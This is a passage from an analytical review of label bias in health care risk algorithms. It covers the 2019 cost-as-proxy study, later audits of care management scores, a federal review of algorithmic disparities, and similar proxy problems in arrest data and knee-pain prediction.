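When no better label exists, researchers can try changing the model's inputs. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) did this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, building on Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then added an artificial advantage for men. Models that used standard numerical summaries of the application texts reproduced the bias, because the summaries revealed gender almost perfectly. At the largest advantage, almost no women remained in the top 20%. Isley and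 colleagues then had language models score each application on hundreds of criteria defined by experts. Models using these rubric embeddings reduced the disparity and selected better-qualified applicants. Because the researchers designed the bias themselves, the experiment does not show how well the method handles biases of an unknown form.

### Is a better label enough?

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that label biases are fixable. Their best evidence was a test on the manufacturer's data, in which the algorithm predicted an index of health and cost instead of cost alone. At the same risk score, Black patients had been sicker than White patients, and the change reduced that gap by 84%.

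In her 2019 commentary on the study, Ruha Benjamin warned that the algorithm's bias should not overshadow the discrimination behind it. She argued that Black patients cost less because institutions value them less. If institutions valued them equally, a model that predicted cost might work similarly for everyone. Changing the label does not change how institutions value patients. In the earlier example of two women with the same illnesses, a new label could get the second woman into the program, but she would still live two bus rides from the clinic.

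The best reply to Benjamin is that care management exists to provide some of what this woman lacks, so a better ranking directs help to people whom the rest of the system serves badly. A hospital can also change a label without waiting for wider reform. Benjamin's warning still applies if the hospital then assumes the problem is solved.

Other critics question whether prediction should settle such decisions at all. They use the term "predictive optimization" for decision rules whose only goal is to predict a future outcome as accurately as possible. These rules appeal to policymakers because adopting whatever predicts best seems to remove hard choices. People who write rules by hand can weigh several goals. A hospital, for example, might favor patients who have nobody to help them at home, even if they are not the sickest. A better label improves the prediction but still leaves out those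 other goals.

Defenders of better labels can answer that comparing labels makes the choice of goals explicit. The 2019 experiments showed how much cost and illness each label would capture, and a hospital could debate those numbers. Human judgment doesn't guarantee fairness either, since doctors at the hospital in the study barely changed the racial pattern in the scores.

But the openness helps only if the people affected can take part. Jacobs and Wallach argue that when researchers present a disagreement about values as mathematics, they hide it from the people with the most at stake. The index that combined health and cost is an example, because it treated a certain amount of illness as equal to a certain amount of money.

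The new index removed most of the gap in the rankings, so it is fair to call that gap "fixable". The word is too strong for the bias as a whole, because the replacement labels also depend on who gets a diagnosis. A new label also cannot show whether the sickest patients gain the most from the program. To find out, a hospital would have to assign some places at random and see who improves.

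## Did audits of other algorithms find the same problem?

An algorithm has the problem found in the 2019 study if its scores predict the label equally well for two groups but, for one group, understate what the user wants to measure.

Researchers have found many health care algorithms that work less well for Black patients. But most published cases have causes other than the use of costs as a proxy for health need, and few auditors have checked a score against patients' health.

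### The audit procedure

*To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* (Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer, 2021), a Brookings article aimed at regulators, explained how to look for label bias. The auditor first names the algorithm's ideal target, the information that would best guide the decision, and its actual target, the variable it predicts. In the 2019 case, the ideal target was future health needs and the actual target was future costs. The auditor then compares the algorithm's score with each target by group, using something as simple as a graph or a regression. Comparison with the actual target can reveal ordinary failures, such as a model that learned from too few patients in one group, while comparison with the ideal target can also reveal label bias.

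The auditor needs only the model's scores and some data on the ideal target, so a company can keep the model itself secret. However, data on the ideal target are often missing.

It can be hard to find out what an algorithm actually predicts. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, imagine a health system whose population health team uses a "risk engine". The team's leader says that it predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional materials reveal that it predicts medical spending over the next year. If an audit finds bias caused by a mismatch between the intended and actual targets, the playbook recommends retraining the model on a better label. If that is impossible, the organization should consider collecting new data or suspending the algorithm.

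Both publications describe label choice bias as common. The Brookings article reports bias in "a wide range of other algorithms", nearly all of it due to biased proxies. The playbook describes wrong targets as "far more common" than algorithms that have the right target but estimate it inaccurately. Its example of the latter is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and is less accurate for Black patients.

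These claims draw on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. The researchers may well be right, since few outsiders have seen so many working systems. But the Brookings article cites no study for its claim. The playbook says the team has replicated its first study with other partners, but the source it cites for this is the 2019 paper itself. Organizations that seek help from experts on biased proxies are also unlikely to be typical. To judge how common the problem is, other researchers would need a list of every algorithm the team audited, including those that passed.

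### What the federal review found

The broadest public evidence comes from *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The review screened 11,500 citations and included 58 studies, 17 of which examined whether algorithms affect racial and ethnic disparities. Eleven of the 17 found that algorithms perpetuated or worsened disparities, five found that algorithms reduced disparities, and one found no disparity with or without the algorithm.

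Eleven out of 17 might suggest that the 2019 result is typical, but the studies describe several different problems.

| Type of tool | Studies | Pattern reported |
|---|---|---|
| Severity scores for rationing intensive care | 4 | Overestimated Black patients' risk of death |
| Eligibility rules for lung cancer screening | 3 | Excluded a larger share of Black people |
| Emergency department triage | 2 | Rated Black or non-White patients as less urgent |
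| Opioid misuse classifier | 1 | Missed more of the Black patients who misused opioids |
| Care management score | 1 | Predicted cost, which understated Black patients' needs |

The study in the last row is the 2019 study. Tipton and her colleagues found no other study of high-risk care management that met their criteria, so their review cannot show whether similar products have the same flaw.

The severity scores have almost the opposite problem. Hospitals considered using them in a crisis to give scarce beds and ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, so a score that exaggerates a patient's risk of death lowers that patient's priority. One study covered 113,158 patients with respiratory failure or sepsis at 27 hospitals. In the group that a common score gave top priority, 5.3% of Black patients died in the hospital, compared with 6.9% of White patients. Black patients therefore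 had to be healthier to qualify. The researchers simulated moving more Black patients into that group until the death rates were about equal, which required adding 2,611 people, or 9.4% of all the Black patients. The result resembles the 2019 swap simulation, but the cause is different. The scores predict the outcome that matters here, death in the hospital, which hospitals record reliably. But they predict it badly for Black patients, and an ordinary accuracy check by race would show that.

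The opioid classifier also failed an ordinary check of its error rates. Judging by patients' answers to screening questions, it missed 32% of the Black patients who were misusing opioids and 17% of the White patients who were. The screening rules for lung cancer, which considered only age and smoking history, would have excluded 48.3% of the Black patients and 35.3% of the White patients in one group of people with the disease. Both figures fell to about 26% when the rules were expanded to admit people flagged by a risk model that used more information. Some of the researchers in the triage studies acknowledged that Black and other non-White patients may really have arrived with less urgent problems.

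The review also covers many studies of formulas that include race. Nineteen studies examined the effect of removing race from the standard estimate of kidney function. Removing it generally led to more diagnoses of kidney disease among Black patients and could make more of them eligible for transplants, but it could also disqualify some from certain drugs and clinical trials. The 2019 algorithm did not use race, so it could not be fixed this way.

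The review also includes some successes. Before the United States adopted a new score for allocating lungs, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. The disparity shrank, but this comparison cannot separate the score's effect from other changes over the decade.

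### How well tested is the remedy?

Forty-four of the studies in the federal review tested ways to reduce bias. The most common approach, used in 24 studies, was to remove race from a formula. Only the 2019 study replaced the outcome that an algorithm predicts.

Tipton and colleagues described this remedy inaccurately. Obermeyer's team built three models as an experiment, to predict chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs, the last of which was still the flawed label. Nobody used the models to enroll patients. Tipton and colleagues wrote that the "model developers" had replaced the old model with these three, which better predicted clinical need and significantly increased Black patients' access to help.

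The direct evidence for changing the label is still the experiment at one hospital and the manufacturer's test on its own data, but a reader who relied on the federal review could conclude that the change had already worked in practice.

### Tests of other care management scores

Several organizations tested their own scores after the 2019 study. NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest safety-net system, treats many people without insurance. *An All-Payer Risk Model for Super-Utilization in a Large Safety Net System* (Ziring, Gogia and colleagues, 2018) noted that scores based on insurance claims work poorly for such patients. The system developed a model that predicts heavy use of acute care from factors that include past visits, social circumstances, insurance and chronic conditions.

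The conference abstract *Homegrown Safety Net System Predictive Model for Risk Stratification* (Li, Newton-Dame and colleagues, 2020) checked the model on 250,191 adults. It compared the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk to those who became heavy users.

| Group | Share of patients flagged | Share of actual heavy users | Heavy users the model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 44.4% | 40.5% | 29.0% |
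| Hispanic | 22.9% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| White | 13.3% | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Other | 19.4% | 19.4% | 25.0% |

Li and colleagues concluded that their model was not biased against Black patients, unlike cost-based algorithms such as the one in the 2019 study. The data do not fully support this conclusion, because the model identified a smaller share of heavy users of care among Black patients than among White patients. More importantly, the test compared predicted use of care with actual use, and the 2019 algorithm also did well when researchers compared its predictions with actual costs.

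Avoidable cost was a better label than total cost in the 2019 experiments, and acute care may be too. But someone would have to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score to find out whether the New York model understates Black patients' needs.

The clearest problem was with Hispanic patients. The model identified only 8.9% of the heavy users among those without insurance, compared with 27.5% among those on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Li and her colleagues suggested that Hispanic patients might use too little care because of their insurance status. If so, their use of care understates their needs, and the true shortfall is larger than the table shows. The team was considering a different cut-off for each group, which would flag more Hispanic patients but would not correct the label.

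Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied a score from Epic, which sells electronic health record systems. A Medicare program required participating clinics to score their patients with an algorithm and then let clinicians adjust the scores. The team presented its results on two posters.

In *Predictive Performance and Algorithmic Equity in a Comprehensive Primary Care Plus Two-Step*, Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues analyzed 463,985 scores from 2017 to 2020 for 94,546 Black and White patients. Epic's original model was not public, so they fitted a new model that converted each score into a probability of hospitalization or an emergency visit within six months. The new model tended to underestimate risk for Black patients and overestimate it for White patients. Clinicians' adjustments made the predictions worse for both groups but slightly narrowed the difference in accuracy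 between them.

This error is in the same direction as the one found in 2019, but it appeared in recorded hospital and emergency use, where a standard audit can find it. Weissman and colleagues did not test the scores against a separate measure of health. They also noted that patients who get care from several health systems may have incomplete records, and that care programs guided by the scores may have prevented some hospital visits.

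The other poster, *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians?* by Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues, examined what clinicians did with the scores. Clinicians were 1.4 percentage points less likely to review a Black patient's score than a White patient's. When they reviewed a score, they raised it slightly more for Black patients. Black patients were also 0.5 percentage points more likely to enroll in care management than White patients with the same score.

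The extra half a percentage point may not be an advantage for Black patients, because the analysis used the score to represent health. If the score understates Black patients' risk, as the first poster indicates, then they are sicker on average than other patients with the same score and should enroll more often, possibly by a wider margin.

### A vendor's null result

Only one of these follow-ups compared scores with illness, and it is a vendor's test of its own product. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) examined two Medicare models sold by Milliman, an actuarial firm. The models predict relative medical and drug costs, so their label is close to the one that caused the racial bias found in the 2019 study.

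Rode and Leida used claims for 135,247 Black beneficiaries and an equal number of White beneficiaries of similar ages. They scored everyone with two models, using data from 2016, and counted their chronic conditions in 2017. In the top 3% of scores from the first model, White patients averaged 21.7 conditions and Black patients 21.5. When they redrew the sample 10,000 times, the difference in this group never exceeded 5%. The second model gave similar results. In the 2019 study, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 26.3% more conditions than White patients.

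Rode and Leida suggested that their models avoided the bias because the models do not use past costs and make little use of past procedures. This fits the later finding by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues that removing such inputs can reduce the harm from a bad label. But Rode and Leida did not test a version that included past costs, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

The null result may be due as much to the patients as to the models. In the study's age-matched sample, Black and White patients had nearly the same number of recorded conditions, but Black patients' average monthly costs were about 7% higher. In the 2019 data, Black patients had lower costs than White patients who were equally sick. Without that gap, a model that predicts cost would probably not produce the same bias. The comparison is rough, because a count of conditions ignores how serious they are.

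The test could also miss real differences in health. Rode and Leida counted only conditions that appeared in claims, and they acknowledged that undiagnosed illness could be another source of bias. Unlike Obermeyer's team, they had no laboratory results. They also excluded people with end-stage kidney disease in 2016. The result is evidence that predicting cost does not always produce a large racial gap in recorded illness, but an independent team should repeat the test with clinical data.

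### Why later audits could miss the problem

Most other audits have compared predictions with recorded use of care. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* describes a bias check that used the model's own labels, which were visits and costs. In 2025, NYC Health + Hospitals published an audit of two more models, one for acute asthma visits and one for unplanned readmissions. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues defined algorithmic bias as a meaningful difference in predictive performance between groups, a definition that can miss label bias.

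Gupta, Sasaki and Crase of the University of California, Davis, found in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model* that their model distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients better in some demographic groups than in others. These differences do not show whether the label means the same thing for each group.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* applied its checklist to four models that predict hospital readmission and judged the target of all four potentially concerning. Whether patients return to the hospital depends partly on their insurance, their willingness to seek care and the resources of nearby hospitals. The review examined the models' design, so it identifies a plausible risk but doesn't measure how much harm it causes.

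### Arrests and knee pain

The argument about labels also applies outside care management. Courts use risk assessments to judge whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data usually record arrests. Some researchers have treated arrests for violent crime as a safer proxy, assuming that they reflect offending more accurately.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). They compared how often Black and White offenders were arrested for violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The size and direction of the racial difference depended on the type of crime and its circumstances. Arrest is therefore an unreliable proxy, but a simple analogy with health costs would be misleading because the errors in arrest data do not all run in the same direction. Police records also omit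 crimes that nobody reported, so they cannot show the full gap between offending and arrest.

Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, studied a medical label in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). Black patients report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade from radiologists. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from physical damage that the standard grades miss.

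A model trained to copy radiologists' grades would miss whatever the radiologists miss, so the researchers trained a model to predict from the X-ray how much pain patients reported. They measured how much of the racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients with the same severity score. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the gap, while the new model's scores accounted for 43%. This suggests that X-rays contain information about Black patients' pain that the standard grades leave out. The result does not identify the damage or show that treating it would relieve the pain, but it is a good example of developers reducing a disparity by training an algorithm on a different label.

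### Has practice changed?

In June 2026 KFF, a health policy organization, released a podcast episode titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, in which Obermeyer discussed AI bias in patient management and how far the industry had come since 2019. The public evidence does not settle the title's question. Some health systems now audit their models by race, but those audits mostly check predictions against recorded care. A better measure of progress would be the number of vendors that have stopped using cost as a stand-in for need, but nobody appears to have published it. Obermeyer testified in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, but he gave no count.

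Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist wants the leaders who buy these tools to demand more information from vendors.

Runquist also notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. In the federal review, 29 of the 44 studies of remedies compared only two racial groups. The first Penn poster left out patients who were neither Black nor White because there were so few. Milliman's analysts excluded 65,387 Asian, Hispanic and Native American beneficiaries because they considered the data insufficient, although the entire 2019 study included fewer people than that. The New York model missed most Hispanic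 heavy users, especially those without insurance, which suggests that some of the largest errors may be in groups that auditors have rarely examined.
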